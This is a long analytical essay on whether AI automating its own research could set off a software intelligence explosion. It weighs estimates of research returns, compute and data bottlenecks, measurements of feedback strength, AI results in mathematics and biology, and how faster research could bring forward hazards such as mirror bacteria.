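The best-known estimates of r come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for Epoch AI. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, they compared growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of published papers, which they used as a stand-in for research labour. If papers doubled while efficiency rose fourfold, r would be 2.

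The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the 90% interval is 1.07 to 3.21, which is entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values below 1, so software progress there could fade even after full automation.

Counting papers misses work that one field borrows from another. Modern language models, for example, use "residual connections", which owe much to computer vision research. Ho and Whitfill also had only one average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume that progress was steady. Chan and colleagues add that computing power grew quickly over the same years. Some of the gains credited to software may have depended on bigger computers, in which case the true r is lower. But the estimates leave out most improvements developers make after a model's main training, and including those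 would raise r.

Chan and colleagues use these figures to calculate how fast progress could accelerate. The averages across the three fields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The calculation assumes that r stays the same and that nothing else slows progress.

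In the same equation, A becomes infinite about two months after the tenfold point, so the forecast relies on the equation very close to where it must break down.

The λ of 1.40 is also suspicious. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, but researchers who work at the same time usually duplicate some effort. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio r is more reliable than either exponent. But the speed of the acceleration also depends on the difference between λ and β. Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged but delays the tenfold point from 17 months to 32.

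Another problem is that the equation includes the number of researchers but not their intelligence. Ord calls the result a labour explosion because it describes more AI workers, not more intelligent ones. Ho and Whitfill point out that endless copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would hardly change the world. Accounting for intelligence could raise r, because one brilliant researcher may achieve what no number of mediocre ones could, or lower it, because intelligence may be harder to improve than efficiency.

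### Can AI researchers manage without more computing power?

The 17-month calculation leaves out the computing power that experiments need. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett raised this problem in 2025. Chan and colleagues cite them in a paper on measuring automation, warning that a shortage of computing power could dampen any acceleration.

Ho and Whitfill correct for this in their technical appendix. They estimate from OpenAI's spending that computing power has about two-thirds of the weight in AI research and labour about one-third. They argue that if AI multiplies the labour while computing power stays the same, r must be divided by three, which lowers their estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6. Cotra's model, which gives labour and experiments equal weight, would halve the original estimates to between 0.6 and 0.95. With either correction, the central estimates imply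 a slowdown instead of an explosion.

Both corrections assume that the weights never change. But a large workforce might adapt to a shortage of computing power by designing experiments more carefully, or it might find that nothing replaces a large test. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) investigates this using 27 yearly observations of how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries.

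They wanted to find the elasticity of substitution, σ, between labour and computing power. If σ is above 1, labour can replace computing power, and r above 1 is enough for an explosion. If σ is below 1, computing power caps research effort. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, in which case a fixed number of human researchers could already have caused one.

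As computing power got cheaper, the companies bought so much more of it per employee that σ was estimated at 2.58. Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments close to the size of the newest models instead of raw computing power. Such experiments have become more expensive because the newest models keep growing. With this measure, σ was −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more of these large experiments.

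The second result is weaker than it looks. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, even though that number is one of the two quantities in the comparison. They warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The assumed ratio is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs 10%, though the two sources may define research differently.

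Even if computing power limits how much AI can speed up software progress, that limit might be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a case where σ is about 0.83, slightly on the pessimistic side of 1. Unlimited AI researchers would then speed up software progress at most about thirtyfold, so a year's progress would take about 12 days. This would still count as an intelligence explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition.

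However, the ceiling depends strongly on σ. If labour and computing power have equal weight, the largest possible speed-up is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is about 30 when σ is 0.83 but only 2 when σ is 0.5. According to an Epoch post that Davidson quotes, nobody has a good estimate of how strongly AI research needs both inputs together.

Much depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Researchers can already make some such predictions, and AI might improve them. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a study finding that improvements to the main stage of training multiplied efficiency by about 2.5 a year in the largest models and by only 1.5 in small ones. Some improvements evidently help only at large scale, where testing them is expensive. This may be because companies expected to build big models and so looked for methods that suit them. If they couldn't get more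 chips, they might look for and find different methods.

Experiments inside the companies could settle much of this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and comparing how much progress they make. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

In practice, the supply of chips won't stay fixed. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop to work more slowly than the software loop. Local opposition also slows it and, according to figures they cite, has led developers to cancel $85 billion worth of American data-centre projects in the past three years.

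### Training runs and data

Training a leading model can take three months or more, and adding researchers doesn't automatically shorten that time. Ord calls the time each round of the loop takes the "generation time". He shows that if it can't fall below some fixed length, A can't become infinite at a finite date, however large the improvement from each round. Growth could still be faster than exponential if each new model brought a bigger improvement than the last.

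This limit could matter early. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the first three doublings take about 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months. If every doubling needed a new three-month training run, the third could not happen that quickly. Progress would settle at four doublings a year, a sixteenfold annual improvement. That pace is only 1.5 times the starting rate, well short of ten times.

Companies can avoid or shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, or by using more efficient methods to reach the same ability with a shorter training run. Chan and colleagues say it isn't clear how far either approach can go.

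Data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues report that, from about 2028, the supply of text on the internet will probably grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. Human demonstrations will also become less useful once AI outperforms the people giving them. Developers have partly solved this in mathematics and coding with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. This method also suits much of AI research because an AI can change a training program and see whether the result improves.

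Researchers disagree about how much software progress depends on data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that most of this progress comes from better data, and a 2024 study, which argues that most of it lets models learn more from the same amount of data, so data need not become a bottleneck. If Millidge is right, AI can keep accelerating its own research only by producing good data itself. It could probably do this for problems with checkable answers, but it has far less to learn from when judging whether a research direction is worthwhile.

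### What if some tasks stay with people?

Suppose AI does 80% of research work instantly and people do the other 20% at their usual speed. Research then goes five times as fast, and adding more AI doesn't speed it up further. If the human share falls to 10%, the speed-up is tenfold, and at 5% it is twentyfold. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that how fast AI takes over the remaining tasks can matter more than the number of AI workers.

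*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two effects of progress in AI. More efficient software supplies more AI labour for the tasks that AI can already do, while more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In the model, the tasks depend on one another, so extra work on some can't fully make up for too little work on others. The model doesn't cover shortages of computing power for experiments or training.

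Chan and colleagues also report a result by Davidson, Halperin and others. If AI takes over research on both software and hardware fast enough, growth can in principle become explosive even though some tasks remain hard to automate. The result doesn't show that automation will be that fast, and nobody has good data on which tasks will resist it longest. At present, choosing what to study looks like one of them, since METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests useful.

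AI may also make rapid progress and then run out of easy improvements, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Even a thousandfold improvement would make training as a whole just under twice as efficient. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stall until somebody improved the other process.

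The loop could also keep going in a narrow area, because it depends only on abilities that are useful for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think AI might get rapidly better at finding more efficient algorithms, and at other work with checkable results, while its other abilities improve at an ordinary pace.

### Is the feedback strong enough now?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, economists from METR and several universities, tried to measure the loop as it stood. They asked whether AI progress would keep speeding up if people, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

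The test resembles the reproduction number of an infection, which says how many new cases each case causes. Here it is the number of further points on the Epoch Capabilities Index that each new point makes possible:

feedback strength = r × (extra research effort per point) × (points gained per unit of software growth)

The group takes r as 1 because both software efficiency and the effort behind it had been roughly tripling every year. They estimate the last factor at about 6.5 from Epoch's data. With these values, the feedback reaches 1, the self-sustaining level, if each index point raises research effort by about 15%. As a rough check, if software efficiency triples and training compute grows four- to fivefold each year, a factor of 6.5 implies that the index gains 16 to 18 points a year, close to the 14 to 16 points in Epoch's data.

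To estimate how much research effort each point adds, the group compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed the older model gave no clear benefit, and used a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. They concluded that the feedback was "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself, though it seemed to be strengthening.

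All the inputs are rough. The group thinks the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and that figure measures only the productivity of workers, who are one part of research effort. But an average since early 2025 could greatly understate the effect of the newest models. The value of r may also be out of date. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than software efficiency, r is below 1 and each index point must add more than 15%.

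METR's report on Anthropic came out seven weeks later. A doubled pace of progress is consistent with weak feedback under the group's own equations. If outside inputs keep growing at their old rates, feedback of strength f eventually multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − f).

| Extra research effort per index point | Feedback strength | Eventual pace, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.33 | 1.5 times |
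| 9% | 0.59 | 2.4 times |
| 12% | 0.78 | 4.5 times |
| 14% | 0.91 | 11 times |
| More than about 15% | More than 1 | Keeps rising |

The group's 9% therefore implies that AI would eventually make progress 2.4 times as fast. According to METR's figures, AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which corresponds to a feedback strength of about 0.4 if the full effect has already appeared. If the effect is still building up, the feedback is stronger. Either way, the November finding is consistent with a loop that speeds up progress a good deal but can't yet sustain itself.

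The table also shows that the threshold matters less than the debate over it suggests. If companies kept adding staff and chips at the usual rate, feedback of 0.91 would make progress 11 times as fast, even though it isn't self-sustaining.

Anthropic's staff polls allow a cruder check on the newest models. The productivity gain that staff reported roughly doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the best internal model. If four index points separate the two models, productivity rose by 19% per point, which is above the threshold. If ten points separate them, it rose by 7% per point. Giving labour only half the weight in research cuts these figures to about 9% and 4%. METR put little trust in the polls, and the size of the gap between the models isn't public. We could therefore already have passed the threshold, but the halved figures suggest that we haven't.

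The index scores should provide better evidence over the next year. If each point adds 9% to research effort, Anthropic's pace should level off at two to three times the old rate. If each point adds more than 15%, the pace should keep rising even when the company's staff and computing power grow no faster than before.

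## Would faster AI research speed up the rest of science and engineering?

Faster AI research would give every other science more artificial labour. How much this would speed up each science depends on how much of its work is thinking. In a study of ageing, for example, running a million copies of an AI researcher would not shorten the time mice take to grow old.

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the best-known case for an enormous effect in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025). They conclude that a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade is more likely than not, provided that companies keep scaling up AI and nobody agrees to slow down. We can now compare several of their figures with newer ones.

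### A century in a decade

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while AI research effort grows about 25-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers who could contribute as much. It grows this fast because each year companies increase their computing power for running models 2.5-fold, and better software lets the same chips run about ten times as many copies of a model with a given ability.

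The tenfold figure is based partly on prices. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and less than three years later a model that scored better on a broad multiple-choice exam cost $0.04. But a cheap model that passes an exam may still be poor at research, so useful research effort has probably grown more slowly than the tenfold figure implies.

They also say that AI effort grows more than 500 times as fast as human effort, which compares annual growth of 2,400% with 4%. The gap is smaller, though still very large, if we count doublings. AI effort doubles every 2.6 months and human effort every 18 years, so AI effort doubles about 80 times as often.

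| What grows | Figure in March 2025 | Newer evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training the largest models | 4.5 times a year | Four to five times a year |
| Efficiency of training software | 3 times a year | About 3 times a year, and probably more at Anthropic |
| Computing power for running models | 2.5 times a year | The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3 times a year |
| Length of task that AI can complete | Doubles every 7 months | Doubles about every 4 months |

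The inputs have therefore grown at least as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed. But this growth matters little for science until AI can do a researcher's job, because running more copies of a system doesn't help if it can't design a good experiment. The argument depends on AI reaching parity, when AI systems together can do almost all the thinking that human researchers do. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought parity was likely within two decades and possible well within one. By extending the seven-month trend, they expected AI to handle many month-long tasks between 2028 and 2031. The newer trend gives 2027, though only for well-defined tasks like those METR uses.

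They then estimate how much AI's research effort would grow in the ten years after parity. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing for lack of electricity, and AI doesn't set off a self-sustaining software feedback loop. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, because companies double the computing power for running models each year and better algorithms contribute a factor of 2.5. Over ten years, that is a ten-million-fold increase. They therefore think their argument holds without a feedback loop, even if chips and software improve more slowly than they do today. Chan and colleagues similarly calculate that, after full automation, software gains at the current pace would enlarge the AI research workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

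Fitting a century of research progress into a decade would take far more than ten times as many researchers, because the remaining problems get harder with each advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Effort that grows 4% a year increases about 50-fold in a century. Doing the same work in a tenth of the time takes about ten times as many researchers at every stage, so effort would have to reach about 500 times its starting level.

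The best evidence on how quickly ideas get harder to find is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020). The paper found that keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and it found the same pattern in crop yields and medicine. Across the American economy, research effort has to double every 13 years just to keep growth steady.

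At that rate, a century of progress takes a 200-fold increase in effort, and making that progress in a decade takes about a 2,000-fold increase. If researchers also duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, the required increase is about 20,000-fold, still far below ten million. So even if ideas are getting much harder to find, that alone wouldn't defeat the argument.

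The conservative scenario, however, depends on software. Chips alone would provide a 1,000-fold increase over the decade, more than the 600-fold requirement but less than the figure of 2,000. Algorithms would therefore have to keep improving for ten years after training runs stop growing, with AI researchers producing most of that improvement.

The argument is weakest on experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that research also needs laboratories, equipment and waiting, so they raise the requirement tenfold, to 10,000. But the size of that increase is an assumption, and it presumes that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If it can't, no number of extra researchers will be enough.

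### How far can thinking speed up research?

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out a similar problem in 1967. A computer with many processors can speed up only the parts of a task that the processors can share, so the remaining parts limit the total gain. The same reasoning applies to research. If thinking takes up a share p of a project's time and AI makes the thinking 100 times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

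1 / ((1 − p) + p/100)

| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times as fast | If it is 100 times as fast | If it takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 91% | 5.5 | 10.1 | 11 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Making a century of progress in a decade requires a tenfold speed-up. If AI makes thinking 100 times as fast but the rest of the work takes as long as before, a field can reach that pace only if thinking currently takes up at least 91% or so of its research time. In a field that spends half its time on experiments, even a ten-million-fold increase in AI effort can at most double the pace.

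But today's split between thinking and experiments reflects what experts' time costs now. A scientist who could spend a month working out which of five experiments is worth doing will often run all five, because a month of her time costs more. If AI made that thinking cheap, she would run fewer. Where thinking and experiments each take half the time, she could still reach a tenfold speed-up if her experiments took, in total, about a fifth of the time they take now. She could roughly achieve that by dropping half the experiments and running the rest two or three at a time.

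MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to reduce the need for physical experiments. They imagine laboratories using the equivalent of millions of years of human work to design the most useful experiments and analyse the results. AI could also find new results in old data, and simulations could replace some physical tests in chemistry, materials science and synthetic biology.

Simulation already works well for some problems. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Determining them experimentally would have taken millions of researcher-years. But DeepMind trained AlphaFold on structures that researchers had spent decades measuring. Nobody has a comparable record of how thousands of new molecules affect the human liver, and an AI company would have to run experiments to create one.

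Running experiments in parallel also has limits. A hundred robots can test a hundred catalysts at once if no test depends on the result of another, but they can't help much when researchers need the result of each experiment to choose the next.

Robots are a further constraint. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, though the robots were improving quickly. They expected mass production to lower robot prices, as it did for solar panels. Solar panel prices fell by a factor of more than 200 while total installed capacity grew 100,000-fold, or about 27% with each doubling of capacity. If robots followed the same path, a tenfold price cut would take about seven doublings of the total number ever made, which factories can achieve, but only over years.

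They also argue that the slowest fields needn't limit overall progress. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, mathematics, computer science and computational biology might advance enough to bring the average across fields to a century's worth of progress. This holds if we count discoveries, but many technologies need advances from several fields. Suppose half of all fields advanced 19 times as fast and the other half didn't change. The average speed-up would be tenfold, but a product that needed advances from both halves would still have to wait for the slower half.

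### Amodei's compressed century

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei made a narrower forecast that, with powerful AI, biology would advance as much in five to ten years as it otherwise would in 50 to 100. He called this the "compressed 21st century". As the head of Anthropic, he stands to gain from such promises, but his essay is also one of the more careful discussions of what intelligence can't do.

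Extra pilots are of little use to an air force that has run out of planes. Amodei applies this idea from economics to AI, asking how much extra intelligence helps when other things are in short supply. He lists five limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. Cells and animals take a fixed time to grow, so he doubts that AI could fit a century of biology into one year.

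He still expects a tenfold speed-up because he thinks a small number of discoveries drive much of the progress in biology, most of them new tools for measuring or changing living things. Scientists had known about CRISPR, a part of bacterial immune systems, for about 25 years before anyone realised that it could edit genes, and more minds might have noticed sooner. If many such tools could be found by connecting known facts, biology has more to gain from extra thinking than one would expect from the time it takes to do laboratory work. Nobody knows how many there are, and we can't work it out from a list of past successes.

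Amodei also thinks trials are slow partly because most new drugs don't work very well. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so testing a drug twice as effective takes about a quarter as many patients. But a better drug would not shorten a trial whose purpose is to find out whether patients are still healthy after five years.

### What has happened in mathematics?

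Mathematics is a natural candidate for the first field that AI might transform, because it is close to pure thinking and a computer can check many of its results. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set ten research problems for AI to solve in a week. The outcome was mixed, and Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* concluded that AI was not about to replace mathematicians.

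That conclusion was soon out of date. In May an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the model took 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to write and check a formal version. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied.

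On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and solutions of special cases for another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model produced a publishable result for roughly 9% of them.

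Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result used $100 to $1,000 worth of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success cost about $1,100 to $11,000, including the failures. A mathematician who spent a month on a problem would usually cost more and might also fail.

Far fewer of the results have had a thorough check. About 42% of the main results come with a computer-checkable proof in Lean, which leaves more than 200 without one. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day because of a sign error and repaired 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 papers in his area and found seven notable and only one formally verified.

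Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that he expected most of the proofs OpenAI published to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). He also wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, since a list of successes can't show which kinds of mathematics are still hard for AI.

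The most famous result is Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released it on 20 November as Lean code instead of an ordinary paper.

Outside experts have since confirmed that the proof is valid and that the code states the hypothesis correctly. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both points the day after the announcement. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes Rubinstein's own checks at the University of Waterloo. Six separate versions of Lean's proof-checking program accepted a shortened version of the proof, and a comparison confirmed that it proves the same statements as the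 original.

The proof could still be wrong if all the checkers shared an undiscovered error, but that is very unlikely. AI researchers' 2023 estimate of 2050 was therefore far too late. Superforecasters also did badly, over a much shorter period. The Forecasting Research Institute found that they gave only a 10% chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

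Understanding the proof will take longer. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of AI, but it is unfinished and relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't itself prove. The Clay Mathematics Institute awards its $1 million Millennium prizes only after publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. Even in mathematics, AI has moved the delay from finding a proof to understanding it. If mathematicians can't learn from the proofs, the next discoveries will also have to come from AI.

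Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that AI's mathematical abilities could speed up medicine and engineering. Better algorithms might do so, but the famous theorems probably won't help much directly. Mathematicians already believed the Riemann Hypothesis and had spent decades working out its consequences. Aircraft designers use approximate solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, so they didn't need to know whether an exact solution can break down.

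An AI good enough to prove the Riemann Hypothesis would not necessarily be as good at planning an experiment. Chan and colleagues think AI could surpass people in mathematics and cybersecurity long before it does so generally. AI's results in natural science have been much more modest, which supports their view.

### What has happened in biology, medicine and materials?

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had contributed to a discovery in biology (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). The New York Times then reported that a Copenhagen group had studied the enzyme system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). Claude may still have contributed something important, but we can't tell how much research time it saved without knowing what the group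 had already told it.

Drug development shows more clearly where the time goes. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find a target for a lung disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and a molecule to act on it. Its researchers published a trial of the drug, rentosertib, in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial had only 71 patients in four groups, so the difference needs to be confirmed in a larger trial.

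Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule ready for safety studies, much less than usual. It then took more than four years to reach the published trial. If AI had done the first stage instantly, the process up to that point would have been only about a quarter shorter. Larger trials would add several years.

AI may save more time by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail, since most candidates never reach patients. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. That is a higher rate than usual. Only four of ten had passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, and this is about the usual rate. Ten drugs are too few to settle the question, but the result suggests that AI had become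 better at designing safe molecules than at working out what causes a disease.

Simulation software has helped at least one drug reach late-stage trials. The companies Nimbus and Schrödinger used it to find zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment, and in December 2025 its new owner, Takeda, reported success in two of these trials. But there is no sign yet of a general surge in new drugs. The American drug regulator approved 53 in 2020, when DeepMind presented the version of AlphaFold that solved most protein structures, and 50 in 2024. Since a drug usually takes ten years or more to develop, these numbers would be much the same even if AlphaFold eventually transforms medicine.

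Several impressive results announced in materials science did not hold up when others checked them. In January 2025 Microsoft researchers described MatterGen, an AI model that designs materials with chosen properties. They made one of its designs in a laboratory, and the measured stiffness came within 20% of the target. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that the compound had been known since the 1970s and was in the model's training data. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) claimed that AI had helped industrial scientists discover 44% more materials. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the paper's author had been a student, said it had no confidence in the data, so the 44% figure is not reliable evidence of AI's effect on science.

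Automated laboratories offer better evidence that AI can shorten the experimental part of research. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for a robotic laboratory to find cheaper ways of making proteins outside living cells, using the results of each round to design the next. After six rounds and more than 36,000 different mixtures, the cost had fallen by 40%.

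This task suited automation unusually well because the reactions take hours, each needs only a tiny amount of liquid, and a machine can measure the result. The team tested only one protein, so the improved recipe may not work as well for others. Still, the project shows that AI can run the whole cycle of designing, testing and learning when experiments are small and quick. The same setup would help much less in a field where every experiment takes a year.

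### From a discovery to its use

For most people, a laboratory result becomes technological progress only when somebody uses it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and getting organisations to adopt them. They argue that the pace of adoption depends on how fast people and institutions can change. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

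Evidence so far partly supports the view that adoption will be slow. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%. AI may still spread faster than electricity did, since software doesn't need new buildings and AI could do some of the reorganising that adoption requires. Slow adoption is also less reassuring about dangerous technologies, because a small group that builds a weapon doesn't need hospitals to adopt it or regulators to approve it.

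Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to have its largest effect by automating ordinary work throughout the economy, rather than through research. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), written for Epoch AI, they argue that formal research accounts for a fairly small part of economic growth, and that companies also grow by installing more machinery and by learning on the job. They also argue that an AI that could do everything a scientist does, including laboratory work and managing people, could probably do most other jobs as well.

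Erdil and Barnett's view is compatible with a great acceleration in technology, but it changes the order of events. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect abundant research to come first and produce the robots that then make industry grow explosively. If Erdil and Barnett are right, the slower sciences will speed up only once AI and robots can also build instruments, run laboratories and manufacture the products. Their order seems more likely for chemistry and medicine, where physical work already takes up most of the time. It fits mathematics badly, since AI transformed that field in 2026 without transforming the economy.

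### Which fields would move first?

Mathematics, theoretical computer science and software would speed up first, because they need few physical experiments and AI can test many of its ideas within seconds. A tenfold speed-up in producing new mathematical results is plausible now, though mathematicians can't read them ten times as fast.

Fields with good simulations or large existing datasets, such as protein design and parts of chemistry, would probably speed up next. Much of their early progress would be better predictions, which would still need testing. Laboratory work with small, quick and repeatable experiments could follow soon after, as the protein project suggests. This includes improving enzymes, microbes and catalysts, as well as some battery research, but not studies of how batteries perform after ten years of use.

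New medicines would take longer because of human trials, although a few very effective drugs could get through trials much faster than usual. Fields that need huge machines or new industrial plants would be slowest. Even if AI proposed a thousand theories in particle physics next year, physicists would still have to build a larger collider to test many of them.

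## Which speculative weapons and hazards could arrive sooner?

Faster research would bring forward any dangerous technology that is physically possible and delayed mainly because nobody knows how to build it. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a burst of technological progress would significantly raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years.

The usual historical example is the atomic bomb, which the United States first used in war in August 1945, about 80 months after the discovery of fission. A tenfold speed-up would have cut that to eight months.

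But much of the 80 months went into factories and materials. Physicists started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942, after 48 months. For most of the remaining 32 months, the Manhattan Project was building and running the plants that produced its uranium and plutonium. Those plants took more than four-fifths of the project's money, while the laboratory that designed the bombs took about 4%. If the first 48 months had gone ten times as fast and the last 32 had not changed, the bomb would have taken about 37 months, which is just over twice as fast overall.

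This rough calculation could be wrong in either direction. Governments spent much of the first four years deciding whether a bomb was worth attempting, and more physicists might not have sped up that decision. But the project also built several kinds of plant at once because nobody knew which would work, and better theory might have made some of that construction unnecessary. For any other technology, we also need to know how much of the delay comes from missing knowledge, how much from physical work, and how much from people not having decided to build it.

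### Possible, earlier or available to more people

AI could affect dangerous technologies in three ways. It could make it possible to build some that people would never have managed without it, speed up the arrival of others that people would have built anyway, or let more people use those that only a few experts could use before.

Earlier arrival raises the total danger only if people handle each technology worse because they have had less time to prepare. That seems likely, but it doesn't follow from earlier arrival alone. Suppose the next century of research will produce ten dangerous technologies, each with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall chance is about 18% whether they arrive over a hundred years or over ten. Compressing the arrivals into ten years makes the yearly risk ten times higher, but for a tenth as long.

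Wider access to a weapon can matter more than its earlier arrival. Suppose that each year, one in a million of the people able to use a weapon would do so. The chance that somebody uses it in a given year is 0.1% if 1,000 people are able to, but 63% if a million are, even though the weapon is no more destructive and people are no more violent.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. A laboratory might eventually build one, but evolution can't, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all the molecules at once.

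In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Some of the 38 scientists had hoped to create them themselves, and most had initially doubted that the risk was serious. They published a 299-page technical report alongside the article.

Adamala and colleagues argue that the immune system might fail to recognise or attack mirror bacteria, because it recognises invaders largely by the shape of their molecules. Bacteria regularly get into the body through tiny breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they could multiply unchecked. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat ordinary bacteria might not eat them. The researchers could not rule out lethal infections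 in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

The direct evidence comes from experiments on separate molecules, which show that the body has trouble cutting mirror proteins into the fragments that alert the immune system, and that these proteins don't reliably trigger antibodies. Nobody has tested a whole mirror bacterium, because none exists. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by scientists at the National University of Singapore, acknowledges that some of the predictions cannot be confirmed without creating the organism.

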